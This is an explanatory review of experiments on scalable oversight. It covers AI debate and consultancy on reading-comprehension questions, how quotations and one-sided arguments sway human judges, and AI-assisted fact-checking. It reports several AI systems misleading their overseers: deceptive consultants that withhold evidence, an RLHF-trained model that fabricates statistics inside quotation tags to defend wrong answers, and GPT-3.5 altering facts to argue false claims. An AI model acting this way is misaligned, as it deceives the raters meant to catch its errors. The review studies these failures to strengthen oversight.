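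In a survey of 91 judges, those who said they had read the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who hadn't, although they may simply have been more careful. Reading the arguments made no significant difference. Fifty-one judges said they used the arguments, while 21 had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after being misled.

The researchers also planted test questions to catch inattentive judges. In the conditions with quotations, they took evidence from an unrelated question and attached it to the wrong option. Across all conditions, the median judge got 88.9% of the planted questions right. These judges usually noticed when a quotation had nothing to do with the answer, as did the raters who saw random Wikipedia sentences in the study by Menick and colleagues. They had much more trouble with quotations that were relevant but misleading.

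### The pull of extra quotations

Each additional quotation supporting an option raised the rate at which judges chose it by 2.8 points, compared with judges who saw only the story. When the arguments were also on the screen, the increase was 4.2 points. On these estimates, an advocate who used three quotations instead of one would gain 5.6 points, or 8.4 with the arguments on the screen. Both gains are at least as large as the amount quotations added to accuracy in the top row of the table.

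Longer arguments had a similar effect. Ten extra words in the argument for an option raised the rate of choosing it by about 1.2 points, and arguments for wrong options were about as long as those for right ones.

These estimates combine right and wrong options, and Parrish and colleagues do not report whether right options came with more quotations. If right options did have more, part of the effect could be judges responding to better evidence, in which case the effect of adding a weak quotation to a wrong option would be smaller than 2.8 points.

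Judges can sometimes be right to count quotations. In a reply to Bowman's post, Beth Barnes, who had run her own debate experiments on a short story, pointed out that the evidence for a reading of a text may consist of many passages that each support it weakly. An honest advocate would then need to show, say, ten such passages and explain why they are strong evidence together, which the limit of three quotations made impossible. But a dishonest advocate can also give three quotations, and a judge with 90 seconds has little time to check whether the passages are independent or even support the option.

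### Five minutes and the option to abstain

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, then tried to make the arguments more useful to judges. New writers wrote a counter-argument to each original argument and could add further quotations. The researchers hired 32 judges through the freelancing site Upwork, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges answered after the first round of material and again after the second.

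Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. At first, the bonuses made it worthwhile to abstain only when a judge was less than 60% sure. The judges were overconfident, so the researchers raised the threshold to 75%. The table shows the first judgment under each scheme. The last column leaves out abstentions.

| Material besides the story | Abstain if less than | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
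|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Quotations and arguments | 60% sure | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Quotations | 75% sure | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Quotations and arguments | 75% sure | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |

The arguments again did not help. Under the weaker incentive to abstain, judges who read them were wrong slightly more often, and more often confidently wrong, but the difference in accuracy was not significant. Counter-arguments did not change this. Under the same incentive, the share of correct answers was 72.8% before judges read the counter-arguments and 72.2% after.

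Judges who saw only quotations and the story apparently had little sense of when the quotations had misled them. When the threshold rose, they abstained on 15 more questions in every 100, giving 11.5 fewer correct answers and 3.4 fewer incorrect ones. About 77% of the answers they withheld would therefore have been right, almost the same as their usual accuracy. The comparison is rough because the threshold changed between rounds and judges had more practice by the second.

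Every judge in this experiment saw quotations. The researchers left out a condition without them because the 90-second experiment had already shown that quotations helped. This experiment therefore tests arguments and can't confirm the earlier result on quotations.

A quotation can't show that something is absent from a story. For example, one question asks about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct option is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong option has bounty hunters in place of the masters. Both advocates quoted the same passage, in which the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The quotation supports what the two options have in common but doesn't help a judge choose between them. The story never mentions bounty hunters, which a judge with the full text can confirm in seconds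 by searching for the term.

### Whether more time helps

Before the main 90-second experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with a smaller group of judges. The limit made almost no difference to accuracy, which was, if anything, slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90, although the paper's appendix also reports that longer limits helped most when judges had only the story. The researchers lengthened the limit over successive rounds, while judges and writers were gaining experience, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the limit from that of experience. In the main experiment, most judges answered before the 90 seconds were up, and judges with longer average times were no more accurate.

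Readers may not score much higher with five minutes than with one. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes for QuALITY questions with all four options. Four participants working alone averaged 48.6%, almost exactly what readers had scored in 45 seconds. A fifth, apparently a gifted speed-reader, scored 89%, but the team excluded this person because the experiment required people who could not do the task unaided. Including that score would raise the average to about 57%.

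The two groups differed in ways that could hide a benefit of time. The hurried readers, unlike those with five minutes, earned a bonus for each correct answer. They also became good at searching, improving from 39.5% in their first round to 58.4% in their last. Still, both results make sense if skimming finds the easy answers quickly and the remaining questions require reading most of the story.

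The results of the two debate experiments are consistent. If judges in the five-minute study had guessed whenever they abstained, those with quotations would have been right about 79% of the time under the weaker incentive. That is only five or six points higher than the accuracy of judges with quotations in the 90-second experiment, even though the five-minute judges had more than three times as long and were the best half of a pool of freelancers. These limits are all far shorter than the 20 minutes needed to read a story, so the experiments can't show how much time judges would need before quotations stopped helping.

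Bowman and colleagues' participants improved far more when they could question an AI assistant about the story. Their accuracy rose to 76.8%, compared with 59.2% for the assistant, a 2022 chat model, on its own. One participant's most reliable strategy was to ask a question, then ask for a quotation containing the answer and check it against the text. This participant chose what the quotation should be about, unlike the judges in the debate experiments, who saw quotations selected by an advocate. However, the assistant also answered questions and explained the plot, and no group received quotations alone, so the experiment does not show how much the quotations contributed.

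Participants' average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, in line with their accuracy. Even at maximum confidence, their combined vote was right only 88% of the time.

### Evidence for one answer or for all of them

The debate experiments always showed quotations for both options, whereas a rater checking an AI answer normally sees evidence for that answer only. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) had already measured the effect of one-sided evidence in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, using shorter texts and no time limit.

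The study used programs called evidence agents, each of which defended one answer to a multiple-choice question. Each agent looked for the sentence in the text that would most increase a question-answering model's confidence in the agent's answer. Some agents tried every sentence, and others learned to predict which one would work best. The questions came from RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese students, and DREAM, a similar set based on short dialogues.

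In one experiment, people saw a single sentence, chosen to support one answer, without the surrounding text. The table shows how often they picked that answer on RACE, where each question has four options.

| Evidence shown | Supported answer is right | Supported answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Sentence chosen by the best learned agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| Sentence chosen by people | 75.1% | 30.4% |

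Attaching a one-sentence quotation raised raters' acceptance of right answers by 22 points and nearly doubled their acceptance of wrong ones. The effect was about the same whether a person or a program had chosen the quotation.

Perez and colleagues then showed people the sentences for all the answers together. One question was what causes many big fires. The text gives carelessness as the cause, but also mentions cigarettes, dry grass and fires that start on their own. People who saw only one agent's sentence chose that agent's answer, while those who saw all four sentences chose carelessness, the correct answer.

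Across 100 questions from each set, this combined evidence made up about a fifth of the text:

| Text shown | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Sentences chosen by people | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Sentences from the best learned agent | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Sentences from the best agent of any kind | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Full text | 82.3% | 93.0% |

On RACE, agents that merely looked for sentences resembling the answer's wording gave the best results, slightly ahead of the learned agents. More persuasive agents could also make people less accurate. On DREAM, people reached 75.0% accuracy with sentences chosen using a larger question-answering model, compared with 83.8% with a smaller one. The larger model's agents were better at finding support for wrong answers and worse at finding it for right ones.

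These readers scored about nine points lower with extracts, while Parrish and colleagues' judges scored about five points higher with quotations. The results are compatible because Perez and colleagues replaced a text of 12 to 18 sentences, which anyone could read in full, with extracts, whereas Parrish and colleagues' judges kept the whole story and used the quotations to navigate it.

Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a two-option QuALITY question. The raters saw the full text and the AI's one-sided argument for its answer. They judged 57.1% of the answers correctly before the AI was trained with RLHF and 41.5% afterwards, which is worse than guessing. With a different reward model, their accuracy fell from 59.2% to 51.8%. They used the full three minutes in both cases, so they weren't trying less hard.

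Some arguments contained passages presented as quotations. In one, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics inside quotation tags, and a rater commented that the statement and statistics showed the answer was correct. Other arguments used real but selective extracts, which could mislead even raters who checked them against the text. Because of the flaw that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the training, the model may have had few genuine quotations to use.

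Wen and colleagues had no group that worked without an AI answer, so they could not measure over-reliance directly. But Parrish and colleagues' judges, with only the story and half as much time to search it, were right about two thirds of the time on two-option questions from the same source. The questions and judges differed, so the size of the gap in accuracy means little, but its direction suggests that hurried raters may do better with no supplied evidence than with a persuasive case for one side, especially if its quotations are not guaranteed to be real.

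## Judges who see only quotations from a hidden text

The judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments could search the story themselves. In two other experiments, judges saw only what speakers quoted from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. With the strongest speakers in each experiment, judges were right 84 to 88% of the time when two speakers defended opposite answers, and 74 to 78% of the time when they heard only one speaker. This gap measures the effect of an opponent who can quote the same story. It can't show how much the quotations helped, because judges saw them in both conditions.

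### Debate and consultancy

Hiding the story from judges simulates a gap in expertise, as does limiting their reading time. Old science fiction works well for this because judges can rarely guess the plot from general knowledge.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took hard questions from QuALITY, the set used in the timed experiments, and left out those that a sentence or two of the story would settle. In a debate, two speakers had read the story, and one defended the correct answer while the other defended a tempting wrong one:

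1. The judge gave an initial probability for each answer.
2. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge updated the probabilities, and either ended the debate or asked questions and requested passages.
4. If the debate continued, the debaters replied in turn, and the judge decided again.

Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlighted in yellow. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters could reveal at most 1.8% of an average-length story per round. The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This rewards honest probabilities and slightly penalizes each extra round. A judge who stops immediately with 50% on the correct answer scores −1, while one who continues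 twice and reaches 90% scores about −0.25.

In a consultancy, the judge questions a single speaker, the consultant, who defends one of the two answers. The researchers picked that answer at random, so about half of the consultants argued for the wrong one, and the judge did not know which consultants these were. Consultants had twice the character limits of a debater, so the maximum amount of text per round was the same as in a debate. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater can rely only on what a possibly deceptive system tells them.

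### Results with human speakers and GPT-4

Nineteen people served as both speakers and judges. Twelve were on New York University's debate team and six were on the research team. The researchers also used a 2023 version of GPT-4 as a speaker, but all the judges were human.

| Speakers | Sessions | Judges correct | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Share of story quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
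| Two people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 3.5% |
| One person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 5.8% |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | about 1.7% |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | about 2.6% |

(The last two shares are estimates from the rounds and characters.)

Human debate and human consultancy differed significantly (p = 0.04), but with this many sessions the true gap could be between about zero and 20 points. The two GPT-4 conditions did not differ significantly.

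Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deception. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. They learned, for example, to ask GPT-4 to summarize the whole story, which could reveal the correct answer.

Human consultants showed judges about two thirds more of the story than human debaters did, but judges were less accurate with consultants. The extra quotations may not have caused the lower accuracy, since judges who are unsure ask for more of them. Participants also advised each other to demand plenty of evidence from consultants, because nobody else would present the other side. Still, a judge can evidently see more genuine text and do worse when one person with a motive to mislead has chosen all of it.

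### How an opponent's quotations change a verdict

One question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to two Cuban agents. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the agents as scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, and a strong quotation supports it. Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

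In the debate, the judge at first gave the wrong answer a 70% chance. The honest debater then quoted later passages in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans in a stolen car, and someone reports finding it there. An earlier quotation had shown that the Cubans were arrested and that they blamed "a fat little Russian". After three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer, partly because the opponent had not contested this evidence.

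In the consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer and kept returning to Pashkov's remark. The judge asked for evidence for the other answer, the opening and closing lines of the story, and Pashkov's thoughts. The consultant admitted that the Cubans were arrested and quoted the line in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but never mentioned where he left it. After 11 turns from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, but suspected that some evidence was still hidden.

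The pattern was common, although Michael and colleagues picked this example for its contrast. Judges had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had not presented important evidence. These percentages are rough because judges made only about 25 mistakes in each condition.

The transcript also shows a flaw in the design. The character limit applied only to the yellow quotations, and the consultant typed long stretches of the story as ordinary text until the judge objected. Judges therefore sometimes saw more of the story than the table suggests, although they couldn't be sure the extra text was accurate.

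A larger weakness is that the researchers did not collect data for the conditions over the same period. Debates began in February 2023, but consultancies only started in June, with a different mix of participants. Judges also learned the correct answer after every session, so they gained experience throughout. After adjusting for which judges took part, the difference between human debate and consultancy was only just significant (p = 0.049).

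### More persuasive AI speakers

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a better controlled version with AI speakers. GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and had the same 900-word limit. Software compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and the judge's screen showed exact matches in green and other quotations in yellow.

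The researchers trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with the others and explained their answers. These judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions, without learning whether they were right.

| What people saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% |
| Consultancy | 78% |
| Debate | 88% |
| The whole story, with no time limit | 89% |

Only the consultancy and debate figures come from the same questions. The 60% comes from 480 judgments on 24 other questions. The 89% comes from Pang and colleagues' readers, who chose among four answers and faced some questions that Khan and colleagues would have excluded as unclear. The 89% is therefore probably too low as an upper limit for the judges' accuracy, and debate may not have brought them as close to people who read the full text as the table implies.

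Debate beat consultancy both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions between rounds (p = 0.048). Letting judges ask questions did not change their accuracy in debates.

Better instructions to the debaters are a more likely explanation than GPT-4-Turbo for why AI debate worked better here than for Michael and colleagues. In an early trial, Khan and colleagues used the older GPT-4 without selecting the most persuasive arguments, and judges still reached at least 86% accuracy. Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters often wasted their quotations, with 35% of the quoted text repeating earlier quotations.

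Judges had some sense of when a debate had misled them. Discarding judgments made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the judgments on finished debates, and 94% of those were correct. The discarded judgments must have been right about 77% of the time. In the five-minute experiment, by contrast, the answers that judges withheld were about as accurate as the ones they gave.

In a survey during the trials, 13 of 16 judges said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judges had failed to draw out the key evidence. These results suggest that the choice of quotations affects accuracy, but the researchers classified the errors afterwards and did not give human judges different quotations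 for the same debate.

### Unverified quotations, tested on AI judges

In one test, Khan and colleagues changed how quotations were labelled, but the judges were AI models, not people. They took finished debates on 150 questions and changed the labels on one side's quotations from verified to unverified, leaving the words as they were. With the original instructions, the judges' accuracy hardly changed, so the models were believing quotations whatever the label. When the researchers told the models more explicitly to trust only verified quotations, accuracy was high if the dishonest side's quotations were labelled unverified and low if the honest side's were.

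The test shows that AI judges need clear instructions to take such labels into account. People may respond differently to a green or yellow highlight. Because the quoted words stayed on the screen, the test measures the effect of the label and provides little evidence about the value of the quotation.

Another test, also with an AI judge, comes closer to isolating the effect of quotations. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates and consultancies that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. This fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that arguments did not help people who already had quotations. But AI judges are an imperfect guide to human ones. They were 76% accurate in debates, compared with 88% for people, and they were overconfident, while people were underconfident.

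### What a control condition would need

In debate, unlike consultancy, judges see evidence for both answers and each speaker can rebut the other. A "double consultancy" keeps only the first of these features by giving the judge a case for each answer from speakers who never reply to each other. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that double consultancy was the strongest of the baselines an earlier study compared with debate. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come simply from hearing both sides.

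One possible reason Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate is that their judges had quotations for both answers even in the condition without arguments, so debate had less to add. In the hidden-text experiments, the comparison group heard only one side. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call consultancy a weak baseline for a related reason: the consultant has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. In their hidden-text experiments, which used only AI judges, debate beat consultancy and answering without the article, but did not beat reading the article.

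To isolate the quotations, researchers would have to randomly assign human judges to different versions of the same debates:

| Change to the debate | What a comparison with the original would measure |
|---|---|
| Replace quotations with accurate paraphrases | The effect of seeing the source's exact words |
| Keep the words but remove the verification marks | The effect of knowing that the words are genuine |
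| Remove the arguments and keep the quotations | The effect of the arguments |
| Tell debaters in advance that nobody can quote | The effect of quotations on both judges and debaters |

The last version requires new debates rather than edits to finished ones, because debaters may be less likely to lie when an opponent can quote the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot, and a judge who can't see the story would have no way to detect it. Running the same versions as consultancies would show whether quotations help less when one speaker chooses them all.

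### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Four recent experiments with human judges tested related questions, but none varied whether judges could see quotations. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. The AI speakers cited reference sources in both conditions, so the comparison again measures the effect of having an opponent. Jain and colleagues also included a one-round AI debate among the nine kinds of help they gave raters.

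An opponent can help even when there is no hidden text to quote. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the people started with a false belief. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Accuracy after debate was far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' debates, but the questions and judges differed too much for the gap to show the effect of quotations.

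Recchia and colleagues showed GPT-4's arguments for both answers to some of their 192 participants before those participants talked to the model. This did not improve accuracy overall, but it did on questions where the model's own answer was wrong. In a second experiment, all participants could check the model's answers online, and they became more confident in those answers even when the answers were incorrect.

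*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used the hidden-text design but varied the rhetoric. Its 369 judges read AI debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story they had not seen. The debaters were told to stick to the story's facts, and one side sometimes used devices such as jargon, fallacies or extra length. These devices moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. Ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. But 8.6 points is close to the gap between debate and consultancy, so an experiment on quotations would have to keep the surrounding arguments the same.

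## Fact-checking with retrieved passages or written explanations

Fact-checkers judge claims about the world, whereas judges in the debate experiments answered questions about a single story. Fact-checkers can read source passages or an AI's explanation of what the passages show. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that raters were about equally accurate with either, but took less than half as long with explanations. When the AI was wrong, however, raters with explanations did worse than raters with no help.

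### Five groups of raters

The claims in *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) came from a game in which Google employees wrote true or false claims based on random Wikipedia pages. Other players saw two claims and had to pick the false one before time ran out. They could spend points on evidence, and the writers earned the most when players answered correctly but needed a lot of time or evidence. The game therefore rewarded claims that are hard to judge by common sense but that evidence can settle.

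Si and colleagues sampled 200 of these claims, half true and half false, and kept to claims that take at least two Wikipedia sentences to check. One true claim is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and put 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged 20 claims with no time limit, and the instructions discouraged them from searching the web. The groups saw:

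- the claim alone
- the claim and ten Wikipedia passages
- the claim and an explanation by GPT-3.5, the 2023 model behind ChatGPT
- the claim and two GPT-3.5 explanations, one arguing that it was true and one that it was false
- the claim, the ten passages and the single explanation, with citations to the passages

The passages averaged 188 words each. Words from the claim were highlighted, and raters had to click to open every passage after the first. GPT-3.5 based its explanations on the same ten passages. Its single explanations were correct on 78.0% of the claims, compared with 59.5% without the passages.

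### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

The table splits each group's accuracy by whether GPT-3.5's single explanation was right. Three of the groups never saw that explanation, so for them the split only separates easier claims from harder ones.

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
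| Claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% | |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

(The two approximate figures are calculated from the split, assuming that 78% of explanations were right.)

Raters who saw explanations agreed with GPT-3.5 on 87% of the claims it got right and 65% of those it got wrong. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed a difference. Accepting every verdict would have made them slightly more accurate, at 78%.

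When the explanation was wrong, raters who saw it were 14 points less accurate than unassisted raters, which is over-reliance as defined earlier. The size of this drop is uncertain because each group made only about 70 judgments on these claims, and the standard error of the difference, calculated from the reported standard deviations, is about 8 points. The 19-point gap between explanations and passages is somewhat more certain.

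When describing how they decided, many raters said that an explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages. They said this even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the AI. Unlike in the hidden-text debates, no software checked these quotations, and raters who saw only the explanation had no passage to compare them with.

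Raters who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled the claim false, then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. Raters can catch that mistake without outside knowledge, but they can't use contradictions to detect a wrong explanation that is consistent.

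Three raters could read an explanation in about three minutes of total working time, not much more than one rater needs for passages. If the three made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right on about 95% of the claims where the explanation is right and 28% of those where it is wrong. Overall accuracy would be about 81%, compared with 73% for one rater with passages, but the three raters would catch even fewer of the AI's errors than a single rater with explanations does.

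Si and colleagues concluded that showing both passages and explanations had no benefit over passages alone. The table suggests a gain of about four points, which is roughly the standard error with 16 people per group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. It is also unclear whether adding passages protected raters from wrong explanations. Si and colleagues describe the reduction in over-reliance as significant in their introduction, but accuracy on claims with wrong explanations rose only from 35% to 43% (p = 0.15 in their own test).

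Raters' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were wrong. When raters who had help made wrong judgments, their confidence still averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who read passages were more confident than those who read only explanations, whether they were right or wrong.

### How accurate the AI has to be

The split makes it possible to estimate when explanations are better than passages. If *p* is the share of claims on which the AI is right, then

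accuracy with explanations = 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)

accuracy with passages = 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*).

Compared with retrieved passages, explanations raise raters' accuracy by 8 points when the AI is right and lower it by 19 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a fraction *p* of cases, explanations give higher overall accuracy when 0.08*p* > 0.19(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.19/0.27, about 70%. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, just above that threshold, so the two groups had almost the same overall accuracy.

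This calculation assumes the four split figures stay the same when the AI's accuracy changes. The figures are also imprecise. Moving the gain and the loss by one standard error each, in opposite directions, puts the break-even point between about 45% and 90%.

Raters with passages did worse on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, even though they never saw its explanations, so those claims must have been harder or had poorer passages. If a better AI explained the same 200 claims, raters with passages would still score 73%. For raters with explanations to match that score, the explanations would have to be right about 73% of the time, since 0.38/0.52 is about 0.73.

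A better AI would probably also make more convincing mistakes. Many raters caught GPT-3.5's mistakes because it contradicted itself, which newer models do less often. If raters judged only 20% of claims correctly when the explanation was wrong, instead of 35%, the break-even point would rise from 70% to about 81%. The best current models are probably above that level on claims like these, so their explanations would probably give higher overall accuracy than passages. Passages would still be better for a rater whose job is to find the AI's mistakes.

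A later experiment fits the estimate. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 people on 140 Chinese news claims, half from before GPT-4o's training data ended and half from after. On the older claims, GPT-4o alone was right 78% of the time. People who used it averaged about 83%, compared with 78% for people who used a search engine. On the newer claims, GPT-4o alone was right only 71% of the time, and its users' lead over the search group shrank to less than one point. Each group had only 12 people, so this is weak support.

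### When the passages lack the evidence

Passages help only if the search system finds the right ones. In Si and colleagues' test set, the ten passages contained every sentence needed to check the claim in 81.5% of cases, and at least one of those sentences in 93.0%. When any needed sentence was missing, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%. Raters in all four groups with help also did worse, especially in the two groups that read passages.

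Still, missing evidence accounts for a minority of GPT-3.5's errors. These percentages imply that it got about 44 of the 200 claims wrong, and that in about 32 of those cases the passages contained all the evidence needed to judge the claim. A rater who read those passages carefully could have found the mistake.

Incomplete passages are hardest to use when a claim depends on a count. The passages retrieved for one false claim, that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, named individual tours but didn't show whether the list was complete. GPT-3.5 listed nine tours from the passages and correctly concluded that the passages did not support the claim. A rater who had both the passages and this explanation noticed only "a couple" of tours and judged the claim true.

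Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, directly measured the effect of a missing passage, using questions that take two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. One question asks which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. An older AI model answered "Alicia Vikander", who is Swedish. The paragraph about the film confirms that she was in it but does not mention her nationality. A rater who sees only that paragraph has relevant, accurate evidence and no way to discover the error.

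The 95 participants each judged ten answers, three of them wrong. Some saw one paragraph per question and others saw both.

| | One paragraph missing | Both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | about 88% | about 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 61% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence in wrong judgments (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.89 |

Giving raters the missing paragraph raised the share of wrong answers they caught from 39% to 53% without making them reject more right answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed because only three answers in ten were wrong. Raters' confidence in their wrong judgments also seemed to rise, although the increase (p = 0.03) did not meet the researchers' threshold after they corrected for multiple tests. Highlighting the important sentences did not change how many wrong answers raters accepted.

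A third group sometimes received a second paragraph that was on topic but useless. Their accuracy was 65% with these paragraphs and 78% with useful ones. Much of the drop came from correct answers, which they accepted 74% of the time instead of 93%. They evidently noticed that the evidence was insufficient, but responded by doubting correct answers.

### Explanations for both sides of a claim

Si and colleagues hoped that raters would think more critically if they saw a case for each side. Showing both sides raised accuracy significantly, from 35% to 56%, where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the single explanation was right. By the same method as before, a single explanation is better if the AI is right more than 60% of the time. With GPT-3.5, showing both sides therefore lowered overall accuracy by about six points, and raters were no more accurate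 than those who read the passages.

In 41.8% of the reasons they gave, raters said they had compared how convincing the two sides were. This is risky because GPT-3.5 could argue well for a false claim by changing a fact. For example, one claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for career wins. The explanation in favour repeated this, and the explanation against gave his correct rank, fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, and a rater without the passages could not tell which was accurate.

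Sometimes GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the side it was given. In another 26.9% of the reasons, raters said that both explanations pointed to the same answer, which they then adopted. Showing both sides may therefore have helped partly because the model could not defend a weak position. Raters would not get this clue from a model that argues either side fluently.

The consultancies and debates that Rahman and colleagues ran on COVID-19 claims were interactive versions of the same idea, with one or two AI advisers. The table splits the results by whether a single adviser was defending the right answer:

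| Adviser | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One, defending the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One, defending the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Two, defending opposite answers | 63% | 70% |

The figures for a single adviser are close to the 87% and 35% that Si and colleagues found with written explanations, even though these people could ask questions and their advisers cited sources. Two opposing advisers are better than one unless the single adviser is right more than about 70% of the time (0.33/0.47).

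Two advisers also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 with two advisers and 0.335 with one. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than people did with one adviser.

### Explanations with the evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no significant increase in over-reliance on the AI when they added explanations. All 208 participants could open two short evidence texts next to the AI's verdict. Each person saw eight claims from fact-checking websites and had five minutes for each. The AI was Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and the researchers picked claims so that it was wrong on exactly half.

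One group saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Both explanations quoted parts of the evidence and described how they related to the claim. A third group saw only the verdict and a certainty score, such as "True" and 73%.

The researchers asked participants to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research" rather than judge whether the claims were true. They chose this task because, in early trials with a true-or-false question, people concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI.

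| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct advice | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used wrong advice | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.70 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| Decisions said to rely on evidence | 71% | 65% | 68% |
| Opened both texts for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The study has no accuracy figure comparable to those of Si and colleagues. The nearest equivalent is the share of decisions in which people used correct advice or declined wrong advice, which works out at 68 to 70% in all three groups. This measure is imperfect because it can be sensible to do more research on a verdict that turns out to be correct.

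All but three people opened at least some of the evidence. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, only 10 to 28% of people clicked them. Explanations made people less likely to open all of the evidence, probably because the quoted extracts often seemed sufficient.

### Why the explanations did less harm

Warren and colleagues suggest that their explanations made mistakes easier to spot by pointing to specific parts of the evidence. In one example, the AI wrongly judged it true that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. The first evidence text, from a tea company, contains the words "Yes, but not all tea bags". The explanation left those words out and quoted the next sentence, which says that the vast majority of brands use bags containing plastic. A reader who checked that quotation in the text would find the contradiction immediately before it.

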